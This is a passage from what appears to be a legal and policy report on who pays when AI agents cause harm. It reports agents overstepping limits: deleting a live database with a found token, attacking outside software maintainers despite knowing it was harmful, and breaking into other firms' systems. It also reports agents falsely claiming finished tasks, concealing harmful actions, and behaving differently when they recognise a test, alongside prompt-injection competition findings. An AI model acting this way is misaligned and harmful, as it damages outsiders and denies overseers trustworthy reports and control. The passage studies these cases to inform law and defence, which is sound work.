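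Insurance may cover losses that contracts leave with the deployer, but insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Many US insurers use standard wording from Verisk's ISO unit. ISO introduced optional exclusions, effective January 2026, for general liability policies, the ordinary business cover for injuries and property damage. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage arising out of generative AI, which ISO defines widely enough to include an agent built on a language model. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a still wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

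Removing the exclusion might not help with claims over wiped records. ISO's general liability wording has not treated electronic data as tangible property since 2001, so a company needs cyber or professional liability cover for such claims. Zick suggests that companies ask whether a cyber policy limits cover for losses from AI-driven incidents, whether it pays when their own AI causes a breach at another organisation, and whether the insurer will require evidence of containment before renewal.

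Specialist insurance is also available. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. Armilla gives the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The policy might never pay out for an agent that has wrongly paid 10% of claims since its first day, if its error rate stays the same.

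### Strict liability or fault

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of carelessness. The EU applies it to manufacturers, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers. The open issue is whether to extend it to deployers, or to business and financial losses.

Supporters of strict liability point out that outsiders cannot protect themselves. Hugging Face did not choose OpenAI's model or its safeguards, and it gained nothing from the test. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Zick quotes, calls such costs "a classic externality". Strict liability would influence how much companies use agents as well as how carefully. Under negligence, a careful deployer pays nothing for accidents that care cannot prevent, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding how many agents to run.

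Opponents of strict liability can answer that the people and programs agents replace also make mistakes. If a company had to pay for all harm caused by an agent's errors, but for harm caused by a fixed program only when the company had been careless, it might keep the program even where the agent was safer. Small deployers would also have to pay for harm caused by a model they cannot inspect.

Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies would otherwise have a reason to replace accountable staff with software. The argument is persuasive, but it supports less than strict liability, because employers are liable only for their employees' wrongful acts. By the same rule, a company would pay for damage its software caused only if a clerk who did the same thing would have been careless.

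Schneier also welcomes a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries, although the ruling could be devastating for the feature. The court rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers themselves. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. His estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number would explain why companies operating at this scale fear having to pay for each error.

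The argument for keeping fault-based liability is that it targets harm somebody could have avoided. A company that follows good practice can then estimate its exposure, and insurers can reward it for following that practice. The Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari, quoted by Stanciuc, opposes further rules because she believes the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The best reply is that the AI Act provides no compensation, and that an outsider who has to prove fault needs records held by the companies they are suing.

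Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, compares AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which the manufacturer would pay. The comparison supports a new law less than it seems to, because the revised directive already treats the charger and the agent alike. A company could not claim under the directive for damage from either one, even if the charger burned down its office.

Existing US law offers little help to supporters of strict liability. Courts impose it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies only if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Office agents are in common use and don't create that kind of risk. A hacking test with the safety filters off is uncommon, but the harm it risks is mainly to data rather than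 physical.

Strict liability is easiest to justify for damage to outsiders who had no dealings with the deployer, because they could not negotiate over the risk or limit the agent's permissions. The case for it is weakest for the deployer's own losses, since the deployer chose the agent and can set its limits. German car law offers a model for compensating outsiders. It makes a car's keeper pay for damage even when the keeper is not at fault, up to a maximum sum, and requires insurance.

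### Who recovers the insurer's, the supplier's and the customer's losses

The German insurer's first step is to ask 900 customers to return the money, since section 812 of the Civil Code lets it reclaim payments it did not owe. A customer who innocently spent the money on something they would not otherwise have bought may be able to keep it. Section 814 also bars the claim if the insurer knew that it owed nothing. The agent may have written "not covered" in its log before paying, but that does not count as the insurer's knowledge, because software does not know things in the legal sense and no employee had read the entry.

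If 630 customers repay, the insurer recovers 252,000 euros and can claim the other 108,000 from the vendor for breach of contract. If the contract validly caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, which are 60,000 euros, the insurer would bear the remaining 48,000. A court might find the insurer half responsible because it had set a limit for each payment but no limit for the weekend's total. The claim would then fall to 54,000 euros, which is below the cap, and the insurer would bear the other 54,000.

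| Loss | Contract | Negligence | Product liability (EU) | Strict liability for deployers (not current law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's 360,000 euros | From the vendor, up to any valid cap | Probably nothing, as the loss is purely financial | Nothing | Nothing, as the insurer is the deployer |
| Supplier's 120,000 euros | From the insurer, subject to their contract | From a company at fault, if the records were on the supplier's own drives; otherwise disputed | Nothing | From the insurer, if the rule covered business data |
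| Customer's 900 euros | From the insurer | Disputed, as a cloud company owns the drive | From the vendor and perhaps the model provider | From the insurer, if the rule covered private data |

The supplier has a contract with the insurer, and German law requires each party to a contract to respect the other's property and interests. The law presumes fault, so the insurer would have to prove it had taken care. That would be difficult if it had given an invoice-fetching agent a login that could delete orders. The supplier could then recover the full 120,000 euros, or less if it had kept no backup.

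Without a contract, the supplier would have to claim in negligence, and its claim would depend partly on where it stored the records. Even a self-employed supplier, who is a natural person, could not claim under the product liability rules, because order records are professional data. In California, AB 316 would stop the insurer from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the supplier would still have to prove negligence and overcome any objection that its loss was purely financial.

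The customer has the smallest loss but can sue the most parties. The deletion looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court would presume a defect, and the vendor would owe the 900 euros unless it rebutted that presumption. Under the old German law, the customer would have received at most 400 euros after the deductible, if that law covered software and data. If the insurer had connected the agent to customers' folders without the vendor's consent, the insurer might itself be liable as the manufacturer.

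Suppose the recovery firm cannot restore the photographs. German law does not normally compensate the sentimental value of lost property, and the product liability rules leave that question to national law. The GDPR may help, because photographs of identifiable people are personal data. Article 82 covers non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and to avoid liability the insurer would have to prove that it was not in any way responsible. The customer would still have to show real distress, and German courts have often awarded only small sums for it.

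## How test results and incidents can shape the rules

A court deciding whether the German health insurer took reasonable care and a regulator judging its security both need to know what people could have expected an AI agent to do at the time. Much of this knowledge comes from red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Since 2025, companies, universities and government institutes have tested agents this way, usually with simulated mailboxes, files and payment tools, and occasionally with real ones.

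### What attackers achieved

Gray Swan, an AI security company, and AISI ran a public competition in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes worth $171,800. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Every model failed at least some of the time on every kind of task.

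The attackers' success depended heavily on how they reached the agent. Those who wrote to it directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who planted text in material that the agent retrieved succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A deployer that controls who may give its agent instructions therefore remains exposed to the more successful kind of attack if the agent also reads email from strangers.

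Testing an attack only once can understate the danger, because a model may respond differently each time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would have been enough to reach 92%, so the agent must have resisted some attacks almost every time. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest attack written for the test. A vendor that tests its agent only against published attacks can therefore get a reassuring result that means very little.

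*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, held in the last quarter of 2025, that tested only planted text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Concealment matters legally because an employee who reads only the agent's final message would not learn of a leak, and the 72-hour period for reporting it to the insurer might not start.

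The drop from 27.1% to single figures doesn't show that agents became that much safer, because the second competition counted every attempt instead of every session and added the concealment test. Comparisons within one competition are more informative. Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's resistance depended more on which company trained it than on its capability. When they reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan held further rounds until August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also describes a public bounty for attacks on agents as companies sell them.

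Competitions measure failure rates, but mostly with simulated tools. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real email accounts, file storage and the power to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to mislead them. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, but did not properly check that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished.

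Shapira and colleagues describe eleven such failures and five cases in which agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge an email's sender. These counts don't measure how often agents fail or resist, since the researchers chose what to try and which cases to describe. The agents could also use any tool and rewrite their own instructions, which a careful deployer would not allow. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, which helps a claimant who must prove that harm was foreseeable.

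### The replay of AISI's July incident

In the most serious run of AISI's July 2026 test, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether clearer information about its target would have stopped it. Just before it submitted the code, the model was relying on a summary of earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary indicating that the project's maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

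After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

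These results would weaken a company's defence if it relied on a written ban or on a model's correct answers about the rules. A written ban is not a reliable control, at least for a model in the middle of a long and difficult task, and a model that correctly answers a question about the rules will not necessarily follow them. Reading the model's reasoning is also an imperfect check, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported continuing the attack.

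The same team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise specified a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model went on to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
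| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier, so its score is less reassuring than it looks. The newer Claude models scored low, but they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had only recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better when its tool results are real, because its reasoning described the test's results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Anthropic met a similar problem when it replayed one of its own incidents. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and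 only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. This suggests that regulators can use a failed test to justify a precaution, but should not exempt a provider because its model passed a test it may have recognised.

### How a finding changes a duty

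Test results can affect what the law requires without being law themselves, because many legal duties depend on facts that the statute leaves open. The GDPR's security duty refers to the state of the art, as does the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. An attack that succeeds in testing changes the assessment of risk, and the state of the art can change when a defence is shown to work. Red-teaming therefore puts the most legal pressure on a deployer that relies on a safeguard that has failed in tests, such as an instruction to the model, when a better one is available, such as a database permission.

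A claimant can show that harm was foreseeable without showing that a complete remedy existed. AISI did not tell the agents in its July test to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). According to Cyber Daily, it later explained that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. A laboratory that ran a similar test in June 2026 could perhaps have made the same argument in court, but the argument would be much less convincing for a test run after AISI's report.

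How quickly a finding counts against a company also depends on the kind of company. A court would expect a vendor of agents to follow security research, while a small dental practice could more reasonably rely on its vendor and on official warnings.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify reasonably foreseeable risks. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, applies this to agents from different companies that work together. In one experiment Nugteren cites, two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, but in under 3% when each worked alone. Nugteren argues that providers will find it harder to call such risks unforeseeable as these combinations become common. Since nobody can test every combination, Nugteren proposes that system providers consider typical situations, such as conflicting instructions,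 and that model providers state what they have not tested. The second proposal would take little effort and would show deployers which tests they have to run themselves.

Codes of practice can turn a finding into a more specific commitment. The EU's code for general-purpose models already lists collusion and poor coordination between agents among the tendencies that providers should evaluate. But the code is voluntary, and tests of one model cannot reveal behaviour that appears only when several models interact.

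Guidance from public bodies is often faster. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued its interim guidance within weeks of the July incidents. The US has moved more slowly. CAISI published its hijacking tests in January 2025 but did not ask companies for evidence to base guidelines on until a year later, as MeriTalk reports.

### Why the EU's cybersecurity standard is already behind

Technical standards have a stronger legal effect than guidance, but they take longer to change. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Committees of experts prepare a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard benefits from the legal presumption of compliance only after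 the reference is published.

The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, shows how a standard can lag behind security research. According to Nannini and colleagues, its January 2026 working documents reflected neither a systematic survey of attacks on agents nor a threat list from the software security group OWASP, because both appeared too late. In early 2026 the draft had not yet gone out for public comment and its text was confidential, so outside researchers could not easily check what was missing. The standards bodies aimed to finish the AI Act standards by the end of 2026 and agreed to shorten the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts.

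If the final version of the standard still omits the missing attacks, a vendor could follow it and be presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, even though its agent was vulnerable to a published attack. An authority could try to rebut that presumption, and the vendor could still face a negligence claim or a GDPR investigation. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 leaves some time to correct the standard.

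One remedy would be to keep the list of attacks in a separate annex and revise it every year. Each revision would still need the Commission's assessment before it could support the presumption, so the Commission would have to work faster too. Nugteren wants practical pilots before anyone fixes standards for interacting agents, which would probably improve the standards but would delay them further. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that companies that help write the standards could weaken the limits on their own agents. Publishing the drafts earlier would help with both industry influence and attacks missing from the list, because researchers could object before the vote.

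### Near-miss reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

The US responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator does not use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

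OpenAI's staff had a comparable warning in May 2026, when they saw an agent reach the internet without permission. A confidential system could have passed that warning to Anthropic and AISI before their own tests went wrong in July. The system could not have passed on a report of Anthropic's intrusion in January, because nobody had noticed the intrusion. AISI or CAISI could take NASA's role, since neither has the power to fine companies.

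The comparison has limits. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, whereas an engineer at an AI laboratory may fear being dismissed for revealing a trade secret, so the law would have to restrain the employer as well as the regulator. Leading laboratories are also so few that readers might identify the source of an anonymous report. When several companies' agents are involved, one company's report may not explain the cause, so investigators would need logs from every company. Nugteren cites a study in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure only 53.5% of the time, and the exact step 14.2% of the time.

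Confidential reporting should also not replace telling those who have been harmed. If an agent has broken into a supplier's portal, whoever reports it privately to a safety institute must also tell the supplier.

### Three ways to write one rule

To act on the finding that agents often obey text they retrieve, EU lawmakers could require deployers to take appropriate measures to prevent outsiders' text from directing an agent's actions. This broad duty would cover future kinds of attack, including instructions hidden in sound or video. But it would add little to Article 32 of the GDPR for companies that already have to secure personal data. The German insurer might not learn whether its measures were appropriate until after a leak.

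A specific control would be easier to follow. For example, a rule could require that once an agent has read text from outside, the mail system holds any message that would send personal data to a new address until a person approves it. An inspector could check this in an afternoon. Because the mail server does the blocking, the control would work with any model, including one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But it covers only email, so lawmakers would need further rules for payments and deleted records. It also takes staff time. If the insurer's agent sent 2,000 messages a day and 3% went to new addresses, staff would have to check 60, which would take two hours at two minutes each. If the number rose to 600, they would probably start approving messages without reading them.

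The third option is a test threshold, under which a vendor may sell an agent for use with health data only if fewer than 1% of attacks in an official test succeed. Based on the second competition's figures, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 would pass with 0.5%, and one built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 would fail with 1.3%. Vendors could choose their own methods and would have a reason to compete on security. A vendor would need about 300 independent attacks, all of which fail, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

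However, that result would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and CAISI's figures of 11% and 81% show how much the choice of attacks matters. Passing would also not make the agent safe, because an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 600 independent attempts.

The specific control is the best of the three for now, because it limits the damage when the model fails. It belongs in guidance or a standard rather than in a statute, so that regulators can replace it when attacks change, and a company should be allowed to use another measure if it can prove that the measure works as well. The broad duty already exists for personal data and can cover failures that the control doesn't prevent. A threshold would be more useful for triggering investigations than for approving agents for use. If the results of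 regular tests of the whole agent, including its permissions, exceeded the limit, the vendor would have to investigate and tell its customers.

### Tests, real use and selective disclosure

A court should not use a competition's success rate, such as 8.5% or even 0.5%, as the probability in Learned Hand's formula, because it doesn't measure how likely a particular company is to suffer an attack. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of the kind tested, since participants in the second competition could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But participants could not adapt their approach over several messages, as a real attacker might. A court can more safely rely on the general findings that planted text was more effective than direct requests and that no model in either competition was immune.

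AISI's replay covers only hacking exercises with the usual filters off, so its rates do not apply to an agent that settles claims. The replay is better evidence that instructions alone may fail to stop an agent, though other kinds of work still need testing.

Outsiders also depend on what companies release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed the January intrusion, and that it came across the intrusion while collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. This discovery is a good argument for requiring outside reviews after serious incidents.

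Access to the competition data is also uneven. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. The public got 95 attacks that had worked on one open model but on no closed one. Keeping the rest private is sensible because criminals could use them. But a data protection authority investigating the insurer may have to decide whether the vendor's safeguards were adequate, and it has no automatic access to the full data. The institutes could share it with regulators in confidence.

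### Legal protection for researchers

Competitions work partly because participants have permission to attack. A researcher without permission risks breaking the same hacking laws as a criminal. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer 3,000 euros under section 202a of the Criminal Code. While investigating a fault for a customer, he had found a password in a company's software and used it to open its database, where he discovered that other people's data were exposed.

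The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is less clear whether it covers research into an agent's misconduct that involves no security flaw. Parliament passed the UK's Computer Misuse Act without a defence for research, though ministers have since said they are considering one. Many AI companies' terms of service also prohibit attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and a researcher who breaks those terms can lose access to the model. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules.

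Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the insurer's claims agent obeys instructions hidden in text. The obvious test is to email it a bill containing a harmless instruction, but if the test goes wrong, the researcher may receive other customers' health records. A statutory safe harbour could protect researchers who use their own insurance policy or an invented customer, stop as soon as they see anyone else's data, and promptly tell the insurer. Even without a statute, the insurer can publish a testing policy that permits such tests and provide a separate mailbox with invented records. A researcher who follows that testing policy would not be entering the insurer's systems without permission.

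## Whether general law is enough or agents need rules of their own

The German insurer can let researchers test its claims agent by publishing a policy, without waiting for a new statute. Many lawyers think existing law can also handle most other problems with agents. Others want rules specific to agents, and in 2026 some governments began to write them.

### The case for general law

The case for general law has four premises: most laws are technology-neutral, so they apply whatever tool a company uses; somebody always deploys the agent and can be held responsible for it; courts adapt old rules to new facts; and rules written for one technology soon go out of date.

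Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI disrupts liability law less than critics assume. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people think, in reply to critics who say agents are too unpredictable and opaque for the usual rules. A court can examine how a drug company tested a medicine and what warnings it gave, even though the company cannot predict which patients will react badly.

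A white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics similarly explains why an agent's autonomy alone should not mean that nobody is responsible, according to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). US enforcement may follow the same line, since FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson refuses to treat agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

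### Neutral wording and missing intent

Tool-neutral wording is enough when a law depends on a result or a role. The GDPR, for example, applied to the claims agent as soon as it opened a customer's record. But a tool-neutral statute can still assume a human wrongdoer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University made a similar point about missing human intent (reported in 葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

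Weil's warning is accurate for the hacking offences but too broad for civil law, because Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence. Even defenders of existing law concede that intent is difficult. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, by an adviser at the security company KnowBe4, suggests asking instead whether the organisation understood what the agent could do and restricted it properly. Those questions suit a negligence case, but a prosecutor who has to prove intentional access cannot rely on the answers instead.

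### When the deployer is also the victim

In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Brinsa, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

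PocketOS had deployed this agent, as the second premise requires, but it was also the victim. It could be partly to blame for leaving the token where the agent could find it. It would have to seek compensation from Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider, whose contracts may limit what it can recover. Anthropic, as the model's developer, probably knows most about how the model behaves, but it may be the hardest of the three to sue.

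Rossini (2026) concludes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential liability gaps remain, especially for model developers. This conclusion is more convincing for the US than for the EU, where the revised Product Liability Directive covers makers of components, though only for individuals' losses. In the US, a third party usually has no contract with the developer and may struggle to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the proposed *AI LEAD Act* would apply product liability law to AI systems, so injured people and attorneys general could sue developers over a defective design or a failure to warn.

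Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' agents work together without any person having arranged it. Srinivasan (2026) proposes that legislators choose a rule in advance. They could make each developer liable for the whole loss, divide it according to fault, or presume that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is mainly responsible. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* would instead attach duties to whoever gave the system its authority. The second approach is better for an outsider. A supplier whose records disappear can identify the insurer it deals with, but may never learn which company's agent coordinated the others. Srinivasan's presumption would be more useful afterwards, when the companies argue about their shares of the loss.

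### Whether courts act in time

Abraham and Sharkey defend the third premise in *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* (2026), and some of the evidence supports them. Jake Moffatt obtained a ruling against Air Canada about 15 months after asking its chatbot about fares. By contrast, the first high-risk duties in the AI Act will apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021.

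Moffatt, however, knew what had gone wrong and whom to sue. Two of the first three victims of Anthropic's agents did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them, so they could not have sued before then. Compensation also does little for a customer whose therapy notes have reached a stranger.

Liability can discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that searches its transcripts for break-ins, as Anthropic did, may produce evidence for the people who sue it. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls relying on after-the-fact liability alone "in certain respects perverse", because society depends heavily on leading developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate and reduce those risks.

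Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) discusses another answer, giving companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose their practices, so that they could be open about failures. But if a company passed its audit and its agent still wiped a supplier's records, the supplier would bear the loss. Immunity would be fair to outsiders only if it came with something like the group's third option, a scheme that compensates victims without proof of fault.

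### Rules that age and regulators who cannot watch

The draft EU standard on AI cybersecurity is good evidence that special rules age quickly, because it was already missing published attacks on agents before it was finished. But section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a special rule from 1999, still covers contracts made by today's agents. It has lasted because the Act defines an electronic agent by the absence of human review, not by how the software is designed. General laws also age. After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, whether a company has "accessed" a website may depend on which computer relays its agent's clicks.

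Another worry is that no regulator can follow what agents do. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing about the AI Act, argue that intermittent checks do not equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions. Kolt (2026) doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work at the speed and scale of agents. If the claims agent settled one claim a minute around the clock, it would settle 525,600 a year, and an inspector who read 500 files would see fewer than one in a thousand. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for three days, whereas Stan reports that the ICO needed two years of scrutiny to secure changes in how ten AI developers handle personal data.

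But regulators have always supervised insurers without watching every clerk, by requiring them to set limits, keep records and investigate mistakes, and then inspecting those controls. DORA already requires the German insurer to have such controls, whatever software it uses. Many software companies and online shops have no comparable duty for agents that do not handle personal data, so the objection is strongest there.

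### What China, Singapore and the ICO add

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) explains that the Opinions distinguish decisions only the user makes, decisions the agent makes with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent makes autonomously. Users must have the right to know about autonomous decisions and keep ultimate control over them.

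Sorting decisions this way would have helped when the claims agent refused a dental bill because of a customer's therapy notes. If someone at the insurer had had to put refusals into one of the three groups, they would probably have noticed that nobody had authorised the agent to make them. The customer's position is less clear, because the "user" who keeps control could be the insurer's own staff.

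The Opinions do not have the force of law, but they aim to set standards for the technical infrastructure that agents will use. They propose strong regulation in high-risk sectors and self-regulation in others.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, updated on 20 May 2026 with input from more than 60 organisations, is also non-binding but applies the same principles to every sector. It recommends that organisations assess how much an agent can do, how easily its actions can be reversed and how independently it works, and limit its tools and data accordingly. It also recommends that they divide responsibilities among the companies involved, test and monitor the agent, and tell users whom to contact if it malfunctions.

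The framework's most useful addition is to consider whether an agent's actions can be reversed. The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, whereas under Singapore's approach the power to delete a live database would itself be a reason for tighter limits. The framework does not cover who pays if those limits fail, but Singapore's media and technology authority published a separate discussion paper on legal responsibility in May. *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, a Solicitors Journal article that describes the paper, predicts that agents will need new legal principles or new applications of old ones, but still starts from the liability of people and institutions.

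The ICO's planned code on AI and automated decisions would carry more legal weight. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, courts and the ICO must take a statutory code into account where it is relevant, although breaking the code is not in itself unlawful. The code could, for example, clarify whether "settle incoming claims" is a specific enough instruction for a processor. The ICO was collecting evidence until 20 November, so companies cannot rely on the code yet. The ICO's code will also cover only personal data, so it would not have helped Hugging Face with the code stolen from it.

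### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration wants the threat of lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules, according to Stanciuc.

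Bessent's description goes further than current US law, which usually requires proof of carelessness or a defective product. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan is closer to his description because it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Just Security's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) agrees with the administration that lawsuits can make companies more careful, but argues that this works only if the law gives victims a claim they can win.

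The administration has already asked for more than lawsuits. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Such a statement can pressure companies, but it cannot create a legal duty to report. The computing association ACM had found a similar weakness in the White House's National Policy Framework of March 2026. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that neither the framework nor the cyber agencies' joint guidance fully resolves who is accountable for agents.

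Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

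The words "should have known" would largely remove the problem of intent for developers. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability. The dispute would be over whether its isolated environment was a reasonable safeguard. The German insurer, as an operator, would face much less legal risk if its claims agent unexpectedly guessed a supplier's password.

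The bill's weakness is that it attaches criminal penalties to what is essentially carelessness. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, a punishment criminal law usually reserves for people who knew they were taking a serious risk. A small developer might abandon a useful security tool rather than risk a jury deciding it had acted unreasonably. A purely civil version would give victims most of the same benefit. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters want both kinds of liability because they expect the combination to give companies a stronger incentive.

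Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill dates from around 1 October 2026 and had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Identifiers, registers, insurance and a duty to stop

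Other proposals would put new duties on companies before anything goes wrong:

| Proposal | Gap it would close | Main cost | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Website owners and victims cannot tell whose agent they are dealing with | Issuing and checking digital credentials | Agent providers and website owners |
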